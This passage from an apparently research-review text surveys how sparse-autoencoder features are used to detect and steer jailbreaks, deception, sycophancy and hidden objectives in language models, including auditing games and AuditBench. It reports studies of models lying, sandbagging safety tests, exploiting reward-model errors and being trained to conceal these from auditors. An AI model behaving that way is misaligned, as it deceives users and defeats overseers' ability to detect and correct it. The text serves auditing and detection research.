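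They gave the model a harmful request by itself and then the same request inside a jailbreak. They averaged each feature's strength over the tokens of the request, leaving out the tokens of the surrounding jailbreak, and calculated

Δᵢ = strength of feature i without the jailbreak − strength with it

After repeating this for 2,020 pairs of prompts, they kept the features that changed in a consistent direction and ranked them by the typical size of the change relative to its variation. To steer, they pushed the highest-ranked features back towards their values without the jailbreak. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions of these features and α is the strength of steering, the change to the activation is

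α(Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …)

where each Δ is now the average over all pairs. This sum is the same for every token, so the dictionary is needed only to choose the vector and not while the model is running.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary steering, which uses the average difference between whole activations. They scored safety from 0 to 100 and chose the strongest steering that lowered scores for knowledge, instruction following or fluency by no more than 10 points. Steering with features raised Qwen 2.5 7B's safety score from 53 to 70, while ordinary steering raised it to 57. In Gemma 2 9B, the two methods scored about the same, at 70.5 and 70.1. Steering with features had a clearer advantage against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

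These results are much better than those for the single feature in Phi-3 Mini. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they used only a handful of features, often chosen by their labels. Their method often needed tens or hundreds of features. Stronger steering still made the model worse, mainly at following instructions.

An auditor who only wants to block harmful requests may not need a dictionary. On the main set of jailbreaks, filtering prompts with OpenAI's moderation service raised Gemma 2 9B's safety score from 56 to 84, compared with 70.5 for steering at the 10-point limit. The filter doesn't alter the model, but the comparison didn't measure how many harmless prompts the filter would block. Against PAIR, steering could reach much higher safety scores than the filter if the user accepted a larger loss in usefulness.

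To test the effect of L0, the researchers repeated the steering with 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on the same layer with different sparsity targets. They found no consistent monotonic relation between L0 and the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A dictionary's reconstruction error didn't predict the trade-off either. They think a dictionary's scores on these general measures matter less than whether it happens to contain useful directions for jailbreaks.

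This is the most direct evidence on whether L0 matters for refusal, but it doesn't show that an auditor can ignore L0. The method selects features again in each dictionary and adds many of them together. If a sparser dictionary splits one concept into ten features, their sum may still point in about the same direction, but a monitor that uses only one of the ten would miss most cases. The 13 dictionaries also came from three sets, so each set had only a few L0 values to compare. The study didn't include a matching comparison of widths.

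### Features that matter when they are silent

The features chosen for Llama 3.1 8B show that what a feature fires on can be very different from what it causes. The highest-ranked feature had a label about freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but others in the top 25 had labels about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. An auditor searching the labels for "refusal" or "jailbreak" would have found none of these.

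All 25 features were weaker when the request was inside a jailbreak, and only six of them fired in any of the training jailbreaks. The jailbreaks seem to work partly by suppressing features that the plain request would activate. A monitor that relies on one of these features firing would therefore miss most attacks, although restoring the features makes the model safer.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B depends on many features, some of which become active only after others are removed. If switching off a feature has no effect, an auditor therefore can't conclude that it plays no part in the behaviour, because another feature may have replaced it.

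### Width and the side effects of steering

Steering with wider dictionaries might have fewer side effects if their features are more specific. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) provides some related evidence. It compares Llama Scope dictionaries with 32,000 and 128,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same layers and texts for both.

The question was whether simple statistics, calculated before steering, could predict a feature's side effects. One of the two main measures was how consistently steering changes the model's output across contexts:

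stability = average of |cos(effect in one context, average effect)|

A stability of 1 means the effect always lies along the same line. The other measure counts how many features at a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. A lower value means fewer side effects.

At both widths, statistics such as the directions of nearby features and the output tokens a feature promotes were better predictors of its side effects than how often or how strongly it fires. Using these predictions to choose features was less reliable in the wider dictionary. With 32,000 features, the group predicted to be clean averaged 0.21 on the collateral measure and the group predicted to be messy averaged 0.28, a statistically significant difference. With 128,000 features, the averages were 0.25 and 0.29, and the difference was not significant.

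Each group had only 25 features, so the change could be partly chance. The change also doesn't show that wider dictionaries cause more collateral damage. The experiment measured damage with a later dictionary whose width also changed, so the averages are hard to compare between widths. Duan sampled 300 general features at each width, without selecting any for their connection to refusal, and steered them on Wikipedia text. Whether a wider dictionary would reduce the damage found in Phi-3 Mini remains untested.

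*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) reports that, at a fixed width, replacing a model's activations with reconstructions from sparser dictionaries made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. But a reconstruction can block an attack just by discarding information the attack depends on, so this result is weak evidence about whether a sparse dictionary has good refusal features.

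The refusal experiments and these two related tests varied the following:

| Study | Dictionaries | Width varied | L0 varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini, 24,576 features, L0 of 32 | no | no |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, one feature reported for each | no | no |
| Assogba and colleagues | Gemma Scope, 13 dictionaries | no | yes |
| Duan | Llama Scope, general features | yes | no |
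| Saiyed and colleagues | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, reconstructions only | no | yes |

### Does a deception feature fire when the model lies?

Most evidence on deception comes from detection, and there doesn't seem to be a published sweep over width and L0 for features that fire when a model lies. The best-known detection results come from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them in situations such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses.

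They also tried probes on a dictionary's features, but these did not improve on the linear probe overall. This fits the results for harmful intent, where a few features also did worse than an ordinary probe. Since they tested only one dictionary, the result doesn't show whether another width or L0 would have matched the linear probe. The linear probe's success shows that activations can contain information about deception even when a deception feature doesn't fire.

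*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a game that rewards lying. Features labelled as being about deception rarely fired when the models lied, and steering with more than 100 of these features failed to stop the lying. In a separate insider-trading test, patterns across many features, used without their labels, distinguished deceptive from compliant responses.

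The labelled features may still have been useful. They may have fired reliably on stories about liars, which are far more common in most dictionaries' training text than examples of assistants lying for their own advantage. Other explanations are possible, such as a more specific feature having absorbed these lies. Comparing several dictionaries on the same lies could help separate these explanations, but these experiments didn't include a controlled comparison.

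More encouraging evidence comes from models that became broadly harmful after narrow training. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice, and the models also behaved badly on unrelated questions. The researchers then looked for features whose directions matched the change that fine-tuning made to the models' activations. One feature in the Llama model fires on text about gaslighting and emotional manipulation. When they amplified this feature and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world, it described controlling what people read and making them feel bad for disobeying.

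The text that activates this feature and the effect of raising it both involve manipulation, but neither shows that the feature fires when the model is manipulating a user. The researchers also switched off ten features related to misbehaviour at one layer of each model. Misaligned answers became considerably rarer but didn't disappear, and the models stayed coherent. This is stronger evidence that the features contribute to the behaviour than raising them would be, because switching them off involves no large artificial increase in their activation.

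But the features also became stronger, though by less, in a model fine-tuned on *good* medical advice. An auditor who knew only that a manipulation feature had become stronger after fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that the training had made the model manipulative. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field would reduce this risk.

The researchers analysed dictionaries with 131,072 features and an L0 of 64. They also released dictionaries with other sparsities for the same models, so it would be fairly easy to test whether the same kinds of features appear at another L0. Testing other widths would require new dictionaries.

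### Sycophancy: agreement, flattery and multiple-choice answers

Sycophancy is the hardest of the three to label, because agreeing with a user is often right. A model that agrees when a user says Canberra is the capital of Australia isn't being sycophantic, but it is if it agrees that the capital is Sydney when it would otherwise answer Canberra. A feature for agreement would fire in both cases, and a feature for flattery might fire in neither, so the sycophantic praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't necessarily detect sycophantic answers.

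Researchers decomposed the refusal vector in Phi-3 Mini and also tried to decompose one for sycophancy. They calculated the difference between the model's activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions, then approximated it with three features from a dictionary at layer 20.

When asked to agree that everyone should eat candy for every meal, the unchanged model disagreed and explained that candy lacks nutrients. With the original vector added, it began its answer with "Yes", but the rest was confused, and adding the vector at higher strength produced gibberish. The approximation was less effective and mostly produced odd compromises, in which the model agreed that eating candy for every meal was *not* a good idea. It didn't produce the same gibberish at high strength, but it also didn't reproduce sycophancy convincingly.

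This may be because none of the three features clearly represented a desire to please the user. One fired on answers, some of them incorrect, another seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and the third fired after a multiple-choice answer. The vector came from multiple-choice questions, so it probably contained information about their format as well as sycophancy. The dictionary probably picked out features for both, or perhaps mainly for the format.

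One of these features seemed to track correct answers instead. On MMLU questions, it fired most strongly on the correct answer 56% of the time, not far below the model's own accuracy of 69%. Three other features did equally well. The result didn't carry over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so the feature may have detected correct answers only in a particular kind of exam question, rather than truth in general.

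The researchers also tried the method on models from Google's Gemma and Gemma 2 families, where no small combination of features reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering. That might be because the dictionaries lacked suitable features, or because sycophancy isn't a combination of a few concepts in those models. They did not sweep over sparsity, and no later sweep over width or L0 appears to measure sycophantic behaviour directly. Auditing games with models deliberately trained to be sycophantic instead test whether auditors can discover the behaviour.

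### Running the missing comparison

An auditor can fill this gap for a particular model with the four-dictionary grid described earlier. The main change is in the labelled texts. For deception, each lie needs an honest answer to a similar question, and both groups should include conversations that are about deception and ones that aren't. For sycophancy, the auditor can give the model the same question with different user opinions:

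| User's opinion | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agrees, though it answers correctly when asked neutrally | sycophantic |
| Wrong | Disagrees | not sycophantic |
| Correct | Agrees | not sycophantic |

Without the last row, any feature for agreement would look like a sycophancy detector. The neutral question matters too, because a model that agrees with a false claim may be unable to give the right answer even when asked neutrally. The auditor should record feature activations while the model generates its answer, since features that fire on the user's message may only represent the opinion in it.

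Steering requires more care than detection, because the same steering strength can have different effects in different dictionaries. In the Llama Scope dictionary with 32,000 features, Duan found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the length of a feature's direction and the size of its effect on the output. Setting every feature to a strength of 10 would therefore favour features with longer directions. It is fairer to try a range of strengths for each dictionary and compare the results where performance on unrelated tasks drops by the same amount.

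Suppose a model lies in 40% of test conversations, and the auditor allows a loss of two points on a knowledge test. These invented figures show how often it might lie after steering with a feature from each dictionary:

| Dictionary | Deception feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, low L0 | 31% | 38% |
| Narrow, high L0 | 22% | 39% |
| Wide, low L0 | 37% | 38% |
| Wide, high L0 | 24% | 37% |

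In this example, L0 matters more than width, and the feature from the wide, sparse dictionary does barely better than a random one. The auditor shouldn't discard that dictionary yet, because several of its features together might work. The feature with the largest steering effect may not be the best monitor, so the auditor also has to check which feature fires on the lies when nobody is steering the model.

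## Ruling out chance, training data and faulty benchmarks

Even with a complete four-dictionary grid, an auditor who has only one dictionary of each kind can mistake chance for an effect of width or sparsity. Suppose training produces a usable deception feature 60% of the time at any width. If the auditor compares one narrow dictionary with one wide one, there is a 24% chance that only the narrow one has the feature, and the auditor might conclude that the extra width eliminated it. Differences in training text or an unreliable test could lead to the same mistake.

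### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using the encoders' detectors and once using the decoders' directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

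Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small open model, each had 32,768 features and shared 42% of them. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unshared features had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its cosine similarity with the feature matched to it in another dictionary was 0.10.

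A new dictionary can lack a feature found in an earlier one and still capture the same information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the others contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 10% of features were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of the other dictionaries, and 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95%. As a group, however, the unstable features covered a similar region of activation space in each dictionary, much as different pairs of axes can describe every point on the same sheet of paper. A k-sparse probe might therefore still detect deception even if a deception feature disappears with a new seed.

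Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many responded to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Stable features more often responded to phrases or broader meanings. A deception feature would probably fire rarely but wouldn't respond to spelling, so it's hard to guess which group it would belong to. Neither study looked at safety concepts.

### How seed dependence changes with width and sparsity

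Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries shared fewer features when they were wider or had more active features, and shared more when they were trained longer. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same effect of sparsity in TopK dictionaries, where raising L0 from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. In JumpReLU dictionaries, the share did not rise steadily and stayed between 3% and 5% at L0 values from 29 to 93. An auditor who chooses a TopK dictionary with a high L0 to avoid mixed concepts may therefore need to train with more seeds to get a clear result.

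The effect of width was less consistent. The table gives the share of unstable features in TopK dictionaries for several models and layers:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

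An auditor can't rely on a figure from another model, or even another layer of the same model. More training may not solve the problem either. In the main GPT-2 setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Public suites of dictionaries may not show how much results depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope dictionary used the same random seed. Two of these dictionaries with the same width but different L0 values therefore probably started from the same weights, which could make them agree more than dictionaries trained with different seeds would.

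### Weight regularisation: more agreement, far fewer features

One way to make dictionaries agree more is to penalise large weights during training. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added this term to the loss, where E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices:

λ_w(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

Their training procedure keeps every decoder direction at length 1, so in practice the penalty affects only the encoder. They tested it with TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, the percentage of alive features that met the strict test for being shared rose from under 2% to about 35%.

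However, most of the regularised dictionary's features collapsed to zero. At an L0 of 40, it had 1,699 alive features, while the ordinary dictionary had 16,384. (Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as alive if its detector and direction had a cosine above 0.1, not if it fired on a sample of text.) The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective width, but they didn't train an ordinary dictionary of that size for comparison.

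The initial agreement of under 2% was also far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found with a similar test, so the penalty might help less where dictionaries already agree fairly well. Agreement alone isn't enough for an auditor, because if regularisation removes the deception feature from every dictionary, the dictionaries will agree perfectly about deception even though none of them can detect it.

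### Training text and the refusal direction

Training text can matter as much as any setting. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU dictionaries on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots.

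The researchers tested how well each dictionary represented refusal. They calculated a refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to rebuild it from a few of each dictionary's features. A single feature from the chat dictionary rebuilt the direction more accurately than 32 features from the Pile dictionary.

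The chat dictionary's most important feature for this task fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The Pile dictionary's most important feature often fired at the end of the assistant's responses and had no obvious connection with refusal. The Pile dictionary's feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general, firing on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Removing the best chat feature's direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the Pile feature's direction worked less well.

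The researchers trained only one dictionary on each dataset for the chat model, so the seed could explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it. ReLU dictionaries depend less on the seed than TopK ones, and the researchers repeated the comparison with the base version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chats represented refusal better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Training on chats therefore mattered more than using the chat model's activations. Fine-tuning on chats also helped in the harmful-intent study described earlier.

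In line with the frequency rule, the researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to get a feature of their own at this width. They didn't test a wider dictionary, but their explanation shows how an auditor could confuse the effects of width and training data. If a narrow dictionary trained on chats has a refusal feature and a wide one trained on web text doesn't, the comparison can't show whether width made the difference. Even dictionaries trained on the same text may differ in chat formatting or the number of training tokens, so the auditor should check those too.

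### Random dictionaries can score well

A dictionary that has learned very little can also score well on a test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with three versions in which part of the dictionary stayed at or near its random starting values. One version kept the encoder's starting weights, and another kept the decoder's. In the third, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

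On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to ordinary dictionaries on several common tests. They scored 0.87 for label quality and 0.69 for sparse probing, against 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary dictionaries. On a test of editing particular facts, the baselines scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't establish that training found the model's real concepts.

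But these baselines aren't completely random, because training still adjusts the rest of the dictionary. Even the decoder's directions can move a lot within their limit. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that point.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a stricter control, replacing the weights of a Gemma Scope dictionary with random ones and adjusting the firing threshold to keep L0 the same. Probes that used five features from the random dictionary had an accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the original on one set of tasks and 0.88 on another. The original was clearly better, but someone who saw only the 0.74 could mistake the random dictionary for a mediocre trained one.

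Chanin also shuffled the decoder, so that each feature kept its activations but got another feature's direction. Probing and label scores hardly changed, because these tests use only the activations, but the fact-editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An auditor who has tested only detection therefore can't tell whether a feature's direction is suitable for steering.

Dictionary features can get high label scores even when the language model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues found this for some features when they trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those dictionaries' features reappeared with a new seed, so comparing seeds exposed a problem that was not visible in the label scores.

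### How much a score varies by itself

Many tests involve random choices, such as which texts to sample and how to start training a probe. To measure the effect of these choices, Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary. Any difference between runs had to come from the test. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, a difference between two dictionaries tested once each has to exceed about 3.93s to be convincing at the usual 95% level. The table shows what this means for four scores:

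| Test | Average score | Smallest convincing difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probe with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Label quality | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Using more datasets made probing much more precise. An audit of one concept usually has only one dataset, so its results may well be noisier than even those in the first row.

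These thresholds account only for randomness in the test, and the choice of training seed adds more. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each. On several tests, including the five-dataset probe with one feature, a different version scored best for each seed, so a comparison using one seed would have picked a winner mostly by luck.

### Testing the tests on known concepts

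Researchers can use the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* to check whether a precise test is measuring the right thing, because they know the data's true concepts. The standard dataset has 16,384 concepts, each with its own direction in 768 dimensions. To make an activation, the program randomly chooses which concepts are present, with realistic differences in frequency and some correlations between them. It then gives each one a strength, removes any specific concept whose more general parent is absent, and adds up the remaining directions.

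The recommended dictionary width is only 4,096, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts. Researchers can match features to true concepts and calculate cosine similarity, precision and recall.

Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on this data and checked whether those with better test scores had also recovered the true concepts better. When probes used one feature per concept, the rank correlation between test score and recovery was 0.70. With 16 features, it fell to 0.49, and almost every dictionary reached an accuracy above 0.99, although the dictionaries' average similarity to the true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Auditors comparing dictionaries should therefore include probes with very few features, since larger probes may succeed with almost any dictionary.

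Two of SAEBench's scores did badly. Targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, barely correlated with the recovery of true concepts. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary made from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At some settings, both scores also fell as dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B received more training. Chanin recommends against using either score, so their trends with L0 in SAEBench's results are weak evidence for choosing a sparsity.

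Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder artificial test, with 3,200 concepts packed into 100 dimensions. Some concepts were thousands of times more common than others, and the dictionaries had the correct width and L0. All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the concepts and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were common ones.

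An auditor could test their procedure on artificial data. They could choose a rare concept to stand in for deception, train dictionaries at two widths and check whether the procedure correctly identifies which dictionaries lost the concept. Each dictionary takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one modern GPU. A procedure that passes might still fail on real deception, because artificial concepts have perfect labels and a single direction each.

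### A design that separates the causes

To show that a particular feature in a published dictionary detects lies, an auditor only needs to test that feature on new labelled texts, since a feature that works is useful even if no other seed would produce it. But to show that width or L0 caused a difference, or that a concept has no feature at a given width, the auditor needs dictionaries trained with several random seeds.

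To rule out chance, the auditor should train several dictionaries for each combination of width and L0, changing only the seed. Five seeds for each of the four combinations in the grid would mean training 20 dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train a dictionary with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens, so 20 of that size would take about ten days on one GPU. An auditor with less time could train five dictionaries for each of just the two combinations that seem to differ.

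Every dictionary should learn from the same text in the same order. A wide dictionary then gets fewer training examples per feature, so if the wide dictionaries lack a feature for the concept, it's worth training one or two of them for longer. If the feature then appears, the original training was too short for that width.

The auditor also needs a separate random dictionary for each width, because larger dictionaries produce more accidental matches. Each random dictionary should have its threshold set so that its L0 matches that of the trained ones, and it should go through the whole procedure, including the search for the best feature.

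### An invented example

Suppose an auditor trains five dictionaries at each of two widths, with the same L0 and training text. In each one, they use one set of texts to choose the best feature that flags no more than 5% of honest conversations. They then measure its recall on 200 other lies:

| Dictionary | 16,000 features | 256,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 90% | 81% |
| Seed 2 | 84% | 72% |
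| Seed 3 | 88% | 85% |
| Seed 4 | 79% | 76% |
| Seed 5 | 89% | 76% |
| Average of the five seeds | 86% | 78% |
| Random dictionary | 12% | 17% |

The averages suggest that extra width lowers recall by 8 points, but an auditor who had trained only the fourth narrow dictionary and the third wide one would have concluded that it raises recall by 6.

To decide whether to believe the 8 points, the auditor compares them with the spread between seeds. The standard deviation is 4.5 points for the narrow dictionaries and 5.0 for the wide ones, or about 4.8 when combined. With S seeds at each width, the smallest convincing difference is

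t × s × √(2/S)

where t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on S. For five seeds, t is 2.31 and the formula gives about 1.5s, which is 7.0 points here. The observed difference is just large enough. With three seeds and the same spread, the formula gives about 2.3s, or 10.9 points, and the auditor couldn't have ruled out chance. (Chanin's paper gives this formula but prints smaller multiples, 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, which leave out a factor of √2.)

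The random dictionaries do far worse than the trained ones at both widths, so lucky matches can't explain the high recall. If the wide random dictionary had reached 70%, a recall of 78% would have been weak evidence that training had produced a deception feature.

This calculation treats the 200 lies as fixed, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on a second set of lies before generalising. Testing many concepts also makes false positives more likely. If width had no effect on any of 20 concepts, about one would still pass the 95% threshold by chance.

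A comparison can be limited to whether each dictionary has a usable feature, for example one with a recall of at least 70%. If all five narrow dictionaries had one and none of the wide ones did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if width made no difference. If four narrow dictionaries and one wide dictionary had a usable feature, the evidence would be much less convincing, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time.

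## Using dictionaries to audit a model with a hidden behaviour

So far, nearly every test has started with a concept that the auditor chose in advance. But an auditor examining a new model may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. An auditing game recreates this situation. The organisers train a model to behave badly in a particular way and to hide it, then ask auditors who haven't been told what the behaviour is to find it.

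Auditing games test whether auditors can discover a model's hidden behaviour. A linear probe can't help until they know what to label, but they can look through a dictionary's active features for hints.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three of them found it, using SAEs among other techniques. But four teams are too few to show which technique led to their success, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Several later audits use AI agents instead of people, because researchers can run an agent many times from the same starting point.

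### Finding a planted objective

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. The hidden behaviour involves reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training by imitating human judgements. The organisers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a study of 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model's odd habits all come from doing whatever it believes reward models will score highly.

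The agents could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent used these tools to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Anthropic calls interpretability tools and training-data search key to winning the game. But the agents behind both figures had all the tools, so the figures don't show how much the dictionary contributed. The figures may also overstate how well the agents would do on other models, since Anthropic used the same game to develop them.

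*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 auditing agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the width or L0 of either dictionary, but the result fits the earlier evidence that a dictionary needs examples of a rare concept to learn a feature for it.

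Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the successful dictionary may have worked as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents, which an auditor who has the data can do directly. When they reran the game with new agents and gave them only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

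In this rerun, the researchers trained a single dictionary on general text, without the invented documents. Access to it did not reliably improve the agents' success rate, whether or not they could also search the training data. It gave them features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the underlying cause of those habits, which was exploiting a reward model's errors.

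The rerun also tested natural language autoencoders, which use one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool could find the cause without access to the training data. This suggests the activations contained information that the dictionary's features did not reveal. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the describing model started as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned from the invented documents.

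### AuditBench: 56 models and one dictionary

Testing a tool on one planted objective can't show whether it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

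The researchers instilled each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good concealment or a method called KTO, which also penalised examples of confession. Applying the four combinations of training methods to 14 behaviours gave 56 models.

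The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. With 16 runs on each target, every condition had 896 runs:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
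| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Dictionary features | little benefit on any type of target |

The three best tools don't require access to activations. Tools that use activations sometimes helped, especially on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with KTO training, the five tools that use activations averaged about 3.5 to 4 percentage points worse than ordinary chat.

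These success rates measure only how often an agent finds a hidden behaviour that exists. All 56 models have one, and an agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. A tool that produces many false alarms could therefore do well in AuditBench and still be a poor basis for concluding that a real model has a hidden behaviour.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the dictionary on layer 50 of the original Llama model, using the chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The dictionary has an L0 of 121. Goodfire's description doesn't give its width, but Neuronpedia's feature numbers for it reach at least 65,279. The researchers used this dictionary for all 56 models and did not train another on any of them. It could show unusual activity in features learned from the original model, but it could not contain a feature learned from the new behaviour.

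Goodfire had also removed what it calls toxic features before releasing the dictionary. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3.5% of features were removed, including dead ones, and that most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crimes. The missing features probably mattered little for finding flattery or false citations, but they could matter a great deal in an audit for help with violent crime, where an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent a concept whose feature was deleted.

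McGrath and colleagues found that dictionaries narrower and sparser than usual were better for steering, and they expected broader ones to be better for classification. A dictionary that works well for steering might therefore be a poor choice for finding hidden behaviours. AuditBench can't test this because it has no second dictionary to compare.

### From a relevant feature to a correct guess

The agents saw only some of the active features. The researchers ran each target on 50 general prompts and kept the 50 strongest features on each token. A language model then removed features that seemed to concern only grammar or formatting. It also scored how well the remaining features on each token fitted a common theme, and the tool discarded tokens that scored below 0.4.

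An average of 121 features are active per token, so keeping only the strongest 50 discards more than half of them. A deception feature that ranked 60th would not reach the agent, even though it had fired. The researchers tuned the theme threshold by trying 11 values, but they tried only one width and L0. If the dictionary tool failed, the cause could therefore be the dictionary, the filters, the prompts or the agent.

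The dictionary helped in some cases. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In models that learned this from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had the dictionary. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

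A difference that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time on one chosen model, but the researchers had 56 models to pick an example from. They also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the filters may suit it unusually well. The features were relevant, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. Still, other tools did better, including two that don't use activations and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

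More often, useful information from a tool didn't lead to a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To study it, they evaluated each tool's output without running an investigation. In one test, a language model read the output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a stronger model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was good evidence for it. The second test is much easier than an audit because the model knows what to look for.

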